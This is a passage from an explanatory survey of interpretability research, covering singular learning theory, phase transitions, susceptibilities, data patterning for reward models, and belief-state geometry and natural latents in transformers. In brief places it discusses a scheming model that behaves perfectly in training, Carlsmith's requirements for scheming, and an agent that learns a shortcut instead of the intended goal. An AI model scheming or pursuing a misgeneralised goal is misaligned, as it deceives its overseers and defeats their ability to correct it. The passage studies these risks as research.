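A *phase transition* is a fairly sudden change from one kind of configuration to another, as when water freezes. SLT predicts such changes for a Bayesian learner, which can switch abruptly from a simple solution to a more accurate one as it sees more data. The working hypothesis of the 2023 proposal is that enough of a network's structure forms in phase transitions for researchers to organise the study of that structure around them. A further conjecture is that most of the sudden changes seen during gradient descent are phase transitions in SLT's sense. The argument for this is that the shape of the loss landscape determines both kinds of change. However, a single training run is more like one particle than a block of ice, and physicists don't speak of phase transitions in one particle.

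If this is right, researchers could detect a transition, find the weights involved, and examine those weights closely. They might even stop a training run when a dangerous capability begins to form. The proposal lists four ways it could turn out to be wrong:

- Transitions are too infrequent. A few large structures form suddenly, but the network acquires almost everything else gradually.
- Transitions are too frequent. They happen almost constantly somewhere in the weights, and nobody can tell which ones matter.
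- Transitions are too large. Each involves most of the network, so researchers have to reinterpret the whole thing every time.
- Transitions are too isolated. Researchers can explain each structure but can't combine the explanations into an account of the final network.

There was already some evidence against the third possibility, since networks can perform very well even when training changes their weights in only a few directions. But the list includes no thresholds, so it is unclear how small a share of the structure would count as too little.

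### Stages in small transformers

In 2024, Jesse Hoogland and colleagues looked for stages in the training of a small *transformer*, the kind of network behind current language models. The network predicts the next *token* (a word or part of a word), and its *attention heads* carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. It had two layers with eight heads each and about 3 million parameters, and they trained it for 50,000 steps on text from the Pile, a large public collection.

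A network like this learns an *induction circuit*. If a text contains "the cat" and later "the", the circuit predicts "cat". At each position, a head in the first layer records the previous token. A head in the second layer then attends to a position whose recorded predecessor matches the current token, and copies the token at that position.

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the local learning coefficient λ at many *checkpoints* (saved copies of the weights) and used the shape of the curve to divide training into stages. The stages coincided with changes in the network's behaviour and internal structure. The network first learned which tokens tend to follow which, then learned common longer phrases, and later formed the induction circuit.

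A single λ for the whole network doesn't show which part is changing. George Wang, Hoogland and others (2025) therefore estimated a *refined* λ for each attention head by varying only that head's weights. In networks whose mechanisms were already known, the refined λ distinguished heads with different functions, and changes in it during training showed the heads becoming specialised.

Some structures form and then disappear. Liam Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied this in transformers that learn regression from worked examples. The transformers first approached a general solution, which works on new problems, and then a memorising one, which relies on recognising problems from the training set. Someone who looked only at the finished network could miss the general solution.

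### Stages in an agent

All these networks learned from fixed data. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to agents whose actions determine what data they get, a case that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues had listed as an open challenge. The method reweights recorded episodes. For example, an episode counts double if the policy being evaluated would produce it twice as often as the policy that produced it.

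They then prove a version of the free-energy formula with regret in place of loss. The proof assumes that no episode can do better than the optimal policy's average result from the same starting point. This assumption holds in deterministic environments but excludes most games of chance, where a lucky player can beat that average.

To test the theory on gradient descent, Elliott and colleagues trained an agent to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on a grid of 11 by 11 squares. In one set of runs, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40 per cent of episodes and equally likely to be anywhere in the rest. The agent typically went through three stages:

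| Stage | What the mouse does | Mean estimated λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 |

Regret stayed roughly level within each stage and fell sharply between stages, while the estimated λ rose. This is what the theory predicts if gradient descent resembles Bayesian learning. These are averages over 25 runs, with settings chosen because they most often produced both transitions. With some other settings, the agent went straight from the first stage to the third. In every run, λ also declined slowly during the third stage although the mouse's behaviour hardly changed, so the network was still reorganising in a way that was not visible in its regret.

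An agent whose training ended in the second stage would run to the corner and ignore cheese elsewhere, much like the agent that learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. According to the formula, a Bayesian learner should prefer the second stage to the third until $n/\log n$ exceeds the difference in λ divided by the difference in regret. The difference in λ is about 203. If the regrets differed by 0.1, the learner would switch after about 20,000 episodes, and if they differed by 0.01, after about 250,000. A rarely punished shortcut could therefore last a long time. Elliott and colleagues leave open how the behaviour of the posterior relates to that of gradient descent, so we can't use these numbers to predict when a real agent would switch.

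### Susceptibilities

λ measures how tightly the data constrain a network, but not which data are responsible. Physicists have a standard way to investigate a similar question about materials, which is to disturb the material slightly and measure the response. A piece of iron in a weak magnetic field becomes more magnetised, and the change in magnetisation per unit of field is its magnetic susceptibility.

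Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, define a *susceptibility* for networks in the same way. A small change in the training data plays the part of the field. The response is the change in some property $g(w)$ of the weights, averaged over the settings near the trained network that fit the data well. (Researchers sample from the same distribution of nearby settings to estimate λ.) If we replace a fraction $h$ of the data with copies of one example $z$, the susceptibility is

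$$\chi_z = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{d\langle g\rangle_h}{dh}\bigg|_{h=0} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big[g,\ \ell_z - L\big],$$

where $\langle g\rangle_h$ is the average of the property, $\ell_z$ is the loss on the example, $L$ is the average loss, and $n\beta$ is the same factor as in the estimate of λ. The second equality makes the method practical. Nobody has to change the data or retrain the network, because the random fluctuations of the unchanged system already contain the response.

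Suppose a model has one weight, $w$, with average loss $w^2$ and loss $(w-1)^2$ on the new example, and the property we measure is $w$ itself. The sampled weights have variance $1/(2n\beta)$, and $\ell_z - L = 1 - 2w$. The covariance is therefore $-1/(n\beta)$, and the susceptibility is $1/(n\beta)$. This implies that replacing 1 per cent of the data will move the average weight by 0.01. We can check this directly, because the new loss, $0.99w^2 + 0.01(w-1)^2$, has its minimum at $w = 0.01$.

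For an attention head, the property Baker and colleagues choose is the rise in loss when only that head's weights vary. The average of this property, multiplied by $n\beta$, is the refined λ. The susceptibility therefore measures whether more of a given example would make the data constrain that head more or less tightly. Each token in its context gets a list of susceptibilities, one for each head. In the 3-million-parameter network that Hoogland and colleagues trained, the second-largest pattern of variation in these lists contrasted repeated phrases with word endings. Among the heads, the same pattern contrasted the induction circuit with the rest of the network, which linked repeated phrases to the circuit that handles them.

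In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied this to Pythia-14M, an open language model with 14 million parameters. They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context, taken in equal numbers from 13 parts of the Pile, then searched for groups of tokens whose lists of susceptibilities were close to one another and far from those of other tokens. They found 510 interpretable clusters, such as words that start sentences, variable names in mathematics, and left brackets in multiple-choice questions. The same token can belong to different clusters in different contexts. For example, a full stop inside a number is in a different cluster from one that ends a statement.

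Their explanation is that the training data contain many patterns, and each token follows its context because of some mixture of them. The token's susceptibilities are the same mixture of the network's responses to each pattern. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore have similar susceptibilities, and so should tokens that differ only in a way the network hasn't learned. The clusters therefore reflect distinctions that the network makes.

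About half of the clusters matched features that another method, the sparse autoencoder, had found in the larger Pythia-70M. Because the two methods are quite different, this agreement is good evidence that at least those clusters are real. The unmatched half might be structure that sparse autoencoders miss or an artefact of the clustering. Gordon and colleagues also found that the clusters remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Researchers have begun to use susceptibilities outside language, as in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026).

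### Which examples matter, and when

An *influence function* estimates how a network's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more in training. The classical version needs the inverse of the *Hessian*, the matrix that describes the curvature of the loss, but a singular network's Hessian has no inverse. In the toy network with weights *u* and *v*, for example, the training loss doesn't depend on *v*, so the curvature in that direction is zero, and inverting the matrix would mean dividing by zero.

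*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer et al., 2025) replaces the inverse with a covariance over nearby weights. Suppose we want to know how training example A affects the loss on a test question B. If nearby weights that do worse on A also tend to do worse on B, then giving A more weight in training should lower the loss on B. This is a susceptibility whose property is the loss on B. Kreer and colleagues report that their method matches the best classical approximations and scales better to large models. It is most efficient for narrow questions, because the classical approximations require a lot of computation before they can be used for any question.

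*Stagewise data attribution*, another proposal from 2025, measures a training example's influence at successive checkpoints and compares the results with the network's stages of development, because that influence can change during training. For example, a network might be learning to name what is in a picture. While it is learning to tell animals from vehicles, a picture of a sparrow could help it classify a shark, since both are animals. Once it has begun to tell animals apart, the same picture might make it slightly worse at recognising sharks. An influence score from the end of training could then have the wrong sign for the earlier stage.

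### From observing to steering

If susceptibilities predict how a change in the data will affect a network, then we can also use them in reverse, to look for a change in the data that will have the effect we want. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, put the susceptibilities in a matrix χ, with a row for each property and a column for each training example. A small change $dh$ in the weight of the examples changes the properties by $d\mu = \chi\,dh$, leaving out constant factors. The smallest change in the data that achieves a desired $d\mu$ is

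$$dh = \chi^{+}\,d\mu,$$

where $\chi^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse, the closest thing to an inverse for a matrix that isn't square.

Their first experiment used the small transformer with the induction circuit. They selected the tokens most strongly linked to that circuit and multiplied their weight in the loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4, training four networks at each setting. With a multiplier of 0, induction heads almost never formed. At 2 and 4 they formed sooner than usual, and at 4 the networks often had three, whereas ordinary networks typically had one. This is not very surprising, since a network is unlikely to learn a skill if the examples that require it don't count toward the loss.

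The second experiment is more interesting for alignment because it tests which of two solutions a network learns when both are perfect on the training data. The task is to decide whether a string of parentheses is properly nested. The training set contains no strings like `))((`, which has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order. A network can therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts.

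When two solutions have the same loss, a Bayesian learner favours the one with the lower λ. So Wang and Murfet looked for examples that would change λ more at one solution than at the other. Suppose three examples have susceptibilities of 3, 0 and 1 at the nesting solution and 0, 3 and 1 at the counting solution. To lower λ by one unit at the nesting solution and raise it by one at the counting solution, the formula reduces the first example's weight by 1/3, increases the second's by 1/3, and leaves the third's unchanged.

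Two types of string stood out in the real data. One type is properly nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, such as `(())))`, and adding more of these should favour counting. The other type has nearly equal counts, but closing parentheses outnumber opening ones for more of its length, as in `))((((`, and adding more of these should favour nesting. Both rules reject both types, so the added strings give the network no direct evidence about which rule is right.

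Wang and Murfet trained 100 networks on each of three datasets and tested them on strings like `))((`, which only a network that checks nesting gets right. Average accuracy was 31 per cent with the original data, 0.4 per cent with more strings of the first type, and 50 per cent with more of the second type. All 100 networks trained with more strings of the first type had learned to count.

Both changes were in the predicted direction, but the second came about in an unexpected way. Adding the strings was predicted to raise λ at the counting solution, but it lowered λ everywhere, most of all at the nesting solution. Wang and Murfet suggest that the formula may have failed because it holds only for very small changes to the data. Still, the experiment shows that developers may be able to influence which rule a network learns without finding an example on which the rules disagree. That would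 matter for a schemer that behaves perfectly in training, although to measure λ at the scheming solution, developers would need a network that already schemes.

Later in the year, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) tried the method on a practical problem in *Patterning in Practice*. A *reward model* is a network that scores answers, which developers use to train chatbots. Reward models tend to give higher scores to long and heavily formatted answers, even when the answers are wrong. The study's model was based on Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion parameters, and trained on 74,508 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer.

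Wang and colleagues targeted the model's losses on three parts of a benchmark called RM-Bench. In the Easy part the correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the wrong one, in the Normal part the styles match, and in the Hard part the wrong answer has the richer style. They aimed for a higher loss on Easy and a lower one on Hard, then retrained the model with the new weights on the training pairs. They swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the roughly 5 per cent of pairs that received negative weights.

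| Accuracy (per cent) | Original | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 |
| Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 |
| Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 |
| Overall | 66.9 | 66.4 |

A model that judged only content would do about equally well on all three parts, and the reweighted model comes closer to doing so. But it gained about as much on Hard as it lost on Easy, so it became less biased but not more accurate overall. Hard accuracy rose from 30 to 66 per cent in chat but barely moved in code. Reweighting the pairs by length alone worked much worse, so the method captured more than a preference for short answers.

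The worst side effect was a fall in Easy accuracy from 96 to 52 per cent on questions that a model should answer rather than refuse. Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal, and confirmed this with an ablation. A second set of targets, which treated each subject separately, improved Hard accuracy by 10 points and overall accuracy by almost 2. But it lost 4 points on a different benchmark, RewardBench 2, where the first set lost about 1.

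The researchers took both the targets and the main test from RM-Bench and consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither benchmark was fully independent. The targets were ordinary losses, and the researchers used neither λ nor phase transitions to choose the weights. The result therefore supports the use of susceptibilities more than it supports the 2023 hypothesis.

### Larger models

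The 9-billion-parameter reward model is the largest network in these studies for which researchers computed susceptibilities directly. The weights they found for its training data also reduced bias in Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, and partly worked for a Llama model with a different design. Other researchers have estimated λ and used related methods on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

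*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) questions what such estimates measure. On Pythia-1B, the paper found that the standard sampler moves each weight by several times its typical size and changes the model's predictions, so it is no longer exploring the neighbourhood of the trained network. Adding a penalty on distance from the trained weights can keep the sampler nearby, but a penalty strong enough to do so makes the estimate reflect the penalty instead of the loss.

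They developed a more local measurement and compared it with a circuit they had identified independently, which predicts the right closing bracket in a string with several types of bracket. They had found the circuit by removing parts of the network and seeing how its predictions changed. It consists of 26 of the network's 144 components (attention heads and the larger blocks between them). They then measured the curvature of the loss around every component at 154 checkpoints.

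When a component's curvature changed, its importance to the predictions tended to change too, with a median correlation of 0.51. But the correlation was almost as high, 0.50, between each component's curvature and the importance of a typical component, so most of the agreement came from a trend across the whole model. A count of the directions in which the data constrain a component, which is closer to λ, was more specific to each component, but it hardly followed the growth of the components in the circuit (median correlation 0.09).

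A simple model shows why λ can miss this kind of growth. Suppose a component multiplies its output by a weight $w$, the trained value is 1, and the excess loss is $\tfrac12 s^2(w-1)^2$. Setting $w$ to 0 removes the component and raises the loss by $\tfrac12 s^2$. If $s$ grows from 1 to 10, the component becomes 100 times as important, but λ stays at 1/2 because the data still constrain one direction. λ is therefore better suited to detecting new structure than to measuring how strong it has become.

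These results are also relevant to whether transitions are too infrequent. Pythia-1B learned to match brackets gradually and only partially, and the curvature of different components changed in very similar ways during training. The induction circuit, which forms quickly, may therefore be a poor guide to how larger models learn other skills. However, Ji and colleagues studied only one model and one artificial task, and the standard sampler detected one relevant ability forming that all of their local measurements missed. At the end of training, the correlation between estimated λ and importance was 0.64 on the artificial strings but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

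### Reservations about the agenda

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning agents, wrote an early review of *Towards Developmental Interpretability*. She considers its agenda one of the most interesting in alignment because it studies deep learning directly and has a powerful mathematical tool. But she is not convinced that phase transitions should be its central object. She would focus on generalisation instead, since an alignment method has to generalise correctly whether or not the network learned suddenly. A good theory of generalisation might also help specify how an AI could infer human values from human behaviour.

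Kosoy also thinks SLT lacks two important pieces. The first is an account of how Bayesian inference relates to gradient descent. Exact Bayesian inference requires far too much computation, so she suggests extending the theory to a practical algorithm. This might be a sampler that approaches the Bayesian answer over time, with some geometric quantity determining how long it takes, just as λ helps determine how much data a learner needs. The second is an account of what makes real network designs special compared with arbitrary singular models, which is close to the question that Murfet conceded to Skalse. She writes that with both pieces, SLT would become the theory for understanding deep learning, and perhaps learning in general.

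Later work only partly answers her. Wang and Murfet still describe the link between gradient descent and the posterior as a hypothesis, although they count their successful interventions as evidence for it. The research has moved closer to her view on phase transitions, because susceptibilities and patterning work at any checkpoint and don't require a transition. Patterning is also aimed directly at generalisation.

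Another proposal, *developmental cognitive interpretability*, would also study development, but it would model the growth of cognitive constructs, the terms we would use to describe a mind, instead of the geometry of the weights. This is closer to what alignment researchers want to know. Carlsmith's requirements for scheming concern what a model understands and wants, and researchers can't infer either from a rise in λ. But λ has an exact definition that applies to any network, while a construct such as "has a long-term goal" would first need a definition and a test that work on a network halfway through training.

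## What networks represent

The local learning coefficient can show that a network has gained some structure, but not what the structure encodes. Two theories are meant to predict what a network will encode. *Computational mechanics* is a branch of physics about the limits of prediction. The research group Simplex uses it to derive what a transformer should encode, given the process that generated its training data. *Natural abstraction*, which John Wentworth developed within agent foundations, is about which concepts different minds should share.

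A *representation* is a pattern of activity inside a network that encodes something about its input. At each token, a transformer's activity includes a long list of numbers called the *residual stream*, which every layer takes as input and adds to.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

A *hidden Markov process* generates tokens from a state that nobody observes directly. At each step it emits a token and either changes state or stays in the same one, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer who knows these probabilities but sees only the tokens can't be sure what state the process is in. The observer's *belief state* is the probability of each hidden state, given the tokens so far.

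Simplex's standard example is a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. In one version, state 1 mostly emits A, state 2 mostly B and state 3 mostly C. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the resulting state's most likely token with probability 0.85 and each of the other two tokens with probability 0.075.

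The observer updates in two steps. The process may have moved, so a state that had probability *p* now has 0.9*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*), or 0.05 + 0.85*p*. The observer then multiplies each probability by the chance that this state would emit the token just seen, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Both steps fit in one formula,

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1},$$

where η is the old belief state, *x* is the new token, and $T^{(x)}$ is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state while emitting *x*. The denominator does the rescaling.

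Suppose the observer starts with no idea of the state and sees A, then B, then A:

| Token | Belief after the possible move | Belief after seeing the token |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | (0.850, 0.075, 0.075) |
| B | (0.773, 0.114, 0.114) | (0.355, 0.593, 0.052) |
| A | (0.352, 0.554, 0.094) | (0.860, 0.119, 0.020) |

The belief depends on the order of the tokens, because the latest token is the best evidence of the present state. After B and then A, the belief would be (0.593, 0.355, 0.052).

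The three probabilities add up to 1, so we can draw each belief state as a point in a triangle, with a corner for certainty about each state. Seeing an A moves every point of the triangle into a smaller triangle shifted towards the first corner. Even an observer certain of state 2 would move to (0.374, 0.593, 0.033). B and C do the same for the other corners. The set of all beliefs the observer can reach is therefore made up of three shrunken, distorted copies of itself, one for each possible last token. Each copy is made up of three smaller copies, one for each possible token before that, and so on forever, which makes the set a fractal.

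Researchers in other fields have also found that a predictor needs something like a belief state. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) traces this idea through reinforcement learning back to 1965, and notes that the advantage of computational mechanics is that it gives the exact geometry. The world-model theorems concern what someone could reconstruct from an agent's choices, whereas here researchers know the process and can check whether the network contains its belief states.

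### A fractal inside a transformer

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues predicted that a transformer trained on tokens from Mess3 would encode this fractal. They reasoned that two pasts that imply different futures will eventually require different predictions, so a predictor that forgets the difference will lose accuracy. The network receives only the tokens and has no direct access to the hidden states.

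They trained a small transformer with four layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers on sequences of ten tokens. For every possible sequence, they calculated the correct belief state *b* and recorded the network's activity *a*. They then fitted a *linear probe*, a formula $b \approx Wa + c$, choosing *W* and *c* to minimise the squared error. The probe's outputs formed the fractal when plotted in the triangle.

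A probe with 64 inputs is flexible, so it might find a pattern that isn't there. But a probe fitted to 20 per cent of the data reproduced the fractal for the other 80 per cent. Shuffling which belief state went with which sequence made the probe map every point to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, and the probe's error fell as the network's predictions improved.

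For Mess3, though, this doesn't show that the network encodes anything beyond its next-token prediction. If the observer gives state 1 probability *p*, the probability that the next token is A is about 0.114 + 0.659*p*. The same formula holds for the other states and their tokens, so a plot of the next-token probabilities is the same fractal at a different scale. A network that encoded only those probabilities would therefore pass the test.

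Shai and colleagues therefore also used a process called RRXOR, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but the observer has to remember the first bit to predict the third. So the belief state after a first bit of 0 is different from the one after a first bit of 1, even though both give the same prediction for the next token.

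RRXOR has 36 belief states. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between these states as the network encoded them, and compared them with the true distances between the belief states and with the distances between the next-token predictions. The $R^2$, the share of the variation in one quantity that another accounts for, was 0.95 for the belief states and only 0.31 for the next-token predictions. This is much better evidence for the theory than the fractal, because the network kept information it did not need to predict the next token. A probe could find the belief states only by using all the layers together.

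The theory implies that a good predictor needs this information, but not that a linear probe can read it. A hand-built transformer solves RRXOR perfectly without encoding the belief states linearly, so the theory alone doesn't explain why training produces a linear encoding. Shai and colleagues also left open whether the network uses the belief states or merely contains them.

### How attention builds beliefs

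Bayesian updating proceeds one token at a time, and each belief depends on the previous one. An attention head instead adds together information copied from all the earlier tokens at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) works out what form belief updating takes under this constraint.

The best a single layer of attention can do is to start from the average belief and add a separate correction for each token, ignoring all the others. In Mess3, the correction for a token shrinks by a factor of 1 − 3*x* with every step back, where *x* is the probability of moving to each of the other states. Suppose *x* is 0.15 and each state emits its own token with probability 0.6. After A and then B, the sum is

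$$(0.333, 0.333, 0.333) + (-0.133, 0.267, -0.133) + 0.55 \times (0.267, -0.133, -0.133),$$

which comes to (0.347, 0.527, 0.127). The correct belief is (0.316, 0.513, 0.171). Adding corrections therefore produces a different fractal from the correct one, and Piotrowski and colleagues found this other fractal in the network's activity just after the attention step. The next part of the network, which processes each position separately, then bends it into the correct shape.

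They first noticed that the head's attention fell by about 1 − 3*x* per step, and derived the rest of the theory from this. The theory then correctly described the vectors the head copies and, except at the first two positions, how the network encodes each token before attention.

Some processes rarely stay in the same state. For these, *x* is above 1/3 and 1 − 3*x* is negative, so seeing an A makes state 1 less likely than average one step later and more likely two steps later. A single head can't produce these alternating corrections because attention weights are never negative. Networks with one head performed worse on such processes, but with a second head they reached the predicted solution, in which the heads supply corrections in opposite directions.

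The theory does not yet explain how the rest of the network transforms one fractal into the other. The additive formula also becomes less accurate when a state emits its own token with probability above 0.6, as in the 2024 experiment.

### Tracking the parts separately

A network that encodes belief states could save space by tracking independent processes separately. A joint belief state for two three-state processes takes eight numbers, because there are nine joint states and their probabilities sum to one. With five such processes it takes 242, and a joint belief state for everything that affects a page of English would be far too big for any residual stream. Tracking each process separately takes only two numbers per process, or ten for all five. This loses no information if the processes are independent, or become independent once the tokens are known.

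In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether a network represents several processes jointly or separately. They ran five simple processes side by side and gave each combination of outputs its own token, 432 in all. Nothing in a token, such as token 347, shows that it stands for five separate outputs. Capturing 95 per cent of the variation in the network's activity would take 135 dimensions if it represented the processes jointly, but only ten if it represented them separately.

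The trained network used 11 dimensions. The five processes also occupied nearly perpendicular directions in the residual stream, so the network could update one without disturbing the rest. The main experiment's network had only 120 numbers in its residual stream, too few to hold a full joint representation, but networks with 480 gave similar results.

The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones, so that tracking the five processes separately would lose information. It does so because a genuine token is evidence about all five processes, but the observer can't tell it from a random one, which is evidence about none. This uncertainty links the observer's beliefs about the processes. Even so, networks compressed their activity to about ten dimensions within a few hundred steps. They spread into more dimensions only later in training, and only if there was enough noise to make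 separate tracking much less accurate. With 20 per cent noise, they stayed close to the separate form throughout.

This is a direct observation of an inductive bias, since the networks first learned a compact solution even though they could also learn a more accurate one. The bias resembles the trade-off between loss and λ in singular learning theory. Simple recurrent networks showed the same bias, though less clearly as they got larger. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues hope that large language models also divide up the world in this way, which would let researchers study one part at a time. But all their data were artificial, and they chose processes for which the belief state and the next-token probabilities can each be worked out from the other. The experiment therefore tests how a network arranges its beliefs, and adds no evidence to the RRXOR result on whether a network represents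 information about tokens beyond the next one.

### Language models trained on text

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test so far on ordinary language models in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They prompted six open models of up to 9 billion parameters with sequences of 20,000 letters, such as "F Q V F Q ...", generated by 40 hidden Markov processes. They had designed 30 of the processes, so the models are unlikely to have seen those in training. The models' predictions improved for the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear probes could read the belief states from the models' activity with a best $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99.

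These figures are less impressive than they look, because probes also did surprisingly well when the letters came from simplified processes in which each letter depended on at most the one before. A comparison with next-token probabilities is more informative. In two of the four families of processes, the models' activity predicted the belief states better than the true next-token probabilities could. In a third family, this was true of roughly half the processes. The comparison is impossible for the fourth family, Mess3.

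Balcells and colleagues also tested whether the models use these beliefs, which the 2024 study had not done. Over the last ten letters, they replaced the activity that encoded the model's belief with the activity for a different belief. The model's predictions moved towards those that fit the new belief, while inserting a random belief had no such effect. This is good evidence that something in the replaced activity affects the predictions. But part of any belief state is the prediction for the next token, and that part alone may have caused the change. Balcells and colleagues say it is unresolved whether the rest affects later predictions.

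Models trained on text can form belief states about a new process as they read, but they may not represent the hidden variables of English in the same way. To get closer to natural language, Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had a language model write ordinary prose while a program shifted its internal activity in one of eight unrelated directions. The program ordered the directions in a ring, kept each one for about 20 tokens on average, and then switched to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea trained a new network of 110 million parameters on this text and calculated what an ideal observer would believe about the current direction.

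A probe recovered these beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.49. But it reached 0.41 on a control network whose training text jumped between the eight directions in any order, so most of the result came from recognising the directions and only a little from tracking how they follow one another. The stronger finding is that, of the 2,520 ways to arrange the eight directions on a ring, the true order fitted the network's average activity best. In the control network, the true order ranked somewhere in the middle.

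Nobody knows what the hidden states are in unaltered text. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched the activity of Gemma-2-9B for groups of features that together fill a triangle or tetrahedron, and found 13 candidates. If such a shape encodes a belief, a point's position in it should predict the next token better than any single feature does. Five of the 13 groups passed at least one of two versions of this test, and none of three randomly assembled groups did.

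Changing the activity also steered the model's writing convincingly in only one of the five groups. That group seems to track whether a text is in the first, second or third person, but a second model used as a judge could not reliably identify the second-person corner. Levinson calls the findings preliminary, which is fair. The theory is well confirmed for small transformers trained on artificial processes and has good support for artificial processes in a prompt. There is not yet much evidence either way for the ordinary text that language models mostly process.

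### Concepts that translate

Computational mechanics studies what information a predictor needs about a single process. Wentworth asks whether two minds that predict the same world equally well will also have matching concepts. If people and networks share concepts, developers might be able to find a human concept inside a network. Otherwise, a network could predict everything correctly using concepts that we can't translate into our own.

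In 2025, Wentworth and Lorell, in *Natural Latents*, gave a precise condition for translation. A *latent* is an unobserved variable that a model uses to explain its observations. Suppose we split the observations into two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$. A latent Λ is *natural* if it satisfies two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once we know Λ, $X_1$ tells us nothing more about $X_2$. Everything the two parts have in common goes through Λ.
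- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to determine Λ.

Half the coins in a bag land heads 40 per cent of the time, and the other half 60 per cent. We draw one coin, whose type is Λ, and flip it in two batches of 1,000. If we know the type, the first batch doesn't help us predict the second, so mediation holds exactly. Each batch will contain about 400 heads or about 600, give or take 15, so either batch identifies the type almost with certainty and redundancy very nearly holds. If each batch were a single flip, mediation would still hold but redundancy would fail, because one head only raises the probability of the type that favours heads from 50 to 60 per cent.

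In the theorem, two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each has a latent that satisfies mediation, but we know nothing else about Bob's. Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is natural.

To prove this, suppose Alice's latent is natural, so that we can calculate it from $X_1$ alone or from $X_2$ alone. Given Bob's latent, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so the results of these two calculations are independent too. But the results are always equal, and independent quantities can only be always equal if they are constant. Bob's latent therefore determines Alice's. Conversely, suppose Alice's latent is a function of any latent Bob could use. Bob could use $X_1$ itself, since $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $X_1$, so $X_1$ must determine Alice's latent. He could equally use $X_2$, so $X_2$ must determine it too.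 Alice's latent therefore satisfies the redundancy condition.

The result still holds approximately when there are small errors. Suppose the coin could have any bias from 0 to 1, and Alice notes only whether most flips in the first batch were heads. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about her answer, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. By the theorem, anyone who knows the coin's bias can then work out her answer with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

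Belief states are an example of a latent that isn't natural. Let $X_1$ be the past of Mess3 and $X_2$ its future, and let Alice's latent be her belief state. It satisfies mediation, because it contains everything the past reveals about the future. But nobody could work out her belief state from the future alone. Suppose Bob uses the true hidden state to explain the same tokens, which also satisfies mediation. Knowing that the process is in state 1 doesn't tell him whether Alice's belief was (0.850, 0.075, 0.075) or (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). Alice and Bob predict the same tokens, but he can't translate her concept into his. So a network would encode different things under the two theories, and evidence that it encodes belief states is not evidence that it encodes natural latents.

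The theorem's conditions are also demanding. An exact natural latent exists only if some fact can be determined from each part alone and accounts for everything the parts share. The heights of a parent and a child are correlated, but no fact meets both conditions, so they have no natural latent. The temperature of a gas is close to a natural latent, because any sizeable chunk of the gas reveals it, and distant chunks are roughly independent once the temperature is known. It is unclear whether the concepts alignment most needs, such as honesty or harm, are similarly close to natural latents. The agents must also agree on how to divide up the observations, and even then they still have to find the translation.

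The theorem doesn't imply that training produces natural latents, but Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that it often should. A natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for what the two parts share, which makes it useful to a predictor with limited capacity. It is also the largest variable that can be recovered from either part alone, so it is useful to a system that must work with missing information.

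Only experiments can show whether this happens. In 2023, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed the work on natural abstraction and criticised, among other things, how few experiments it included. Wentworth and Lorell's paper improves the theory but adds little experimental evidence. Its only numerical example is the coin, and its evidence about networks comes from other people's work, especially the finding that different networks come to represent things in similar ways.

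### Whether networks converge

Minyoung Huh and colleagues made the best-known case for this in 2024 with the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes it as the hypothesis that models' representations approach one ideal representation of the world's statistical structure as the models grow and improve, whatever their design and whether they learn from images or text.

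The main evidence was *neighbour overlap*. To measure it, we give two models the same 1,000 items, pick one item, and find the ten others that each model represents as most similar to it. If the two lists share three items, the overlap is 30 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent by chance. Other measures are global. *Centred kernel alignment* (CKA), for example, compares the two models' similarities between all pairs of items.

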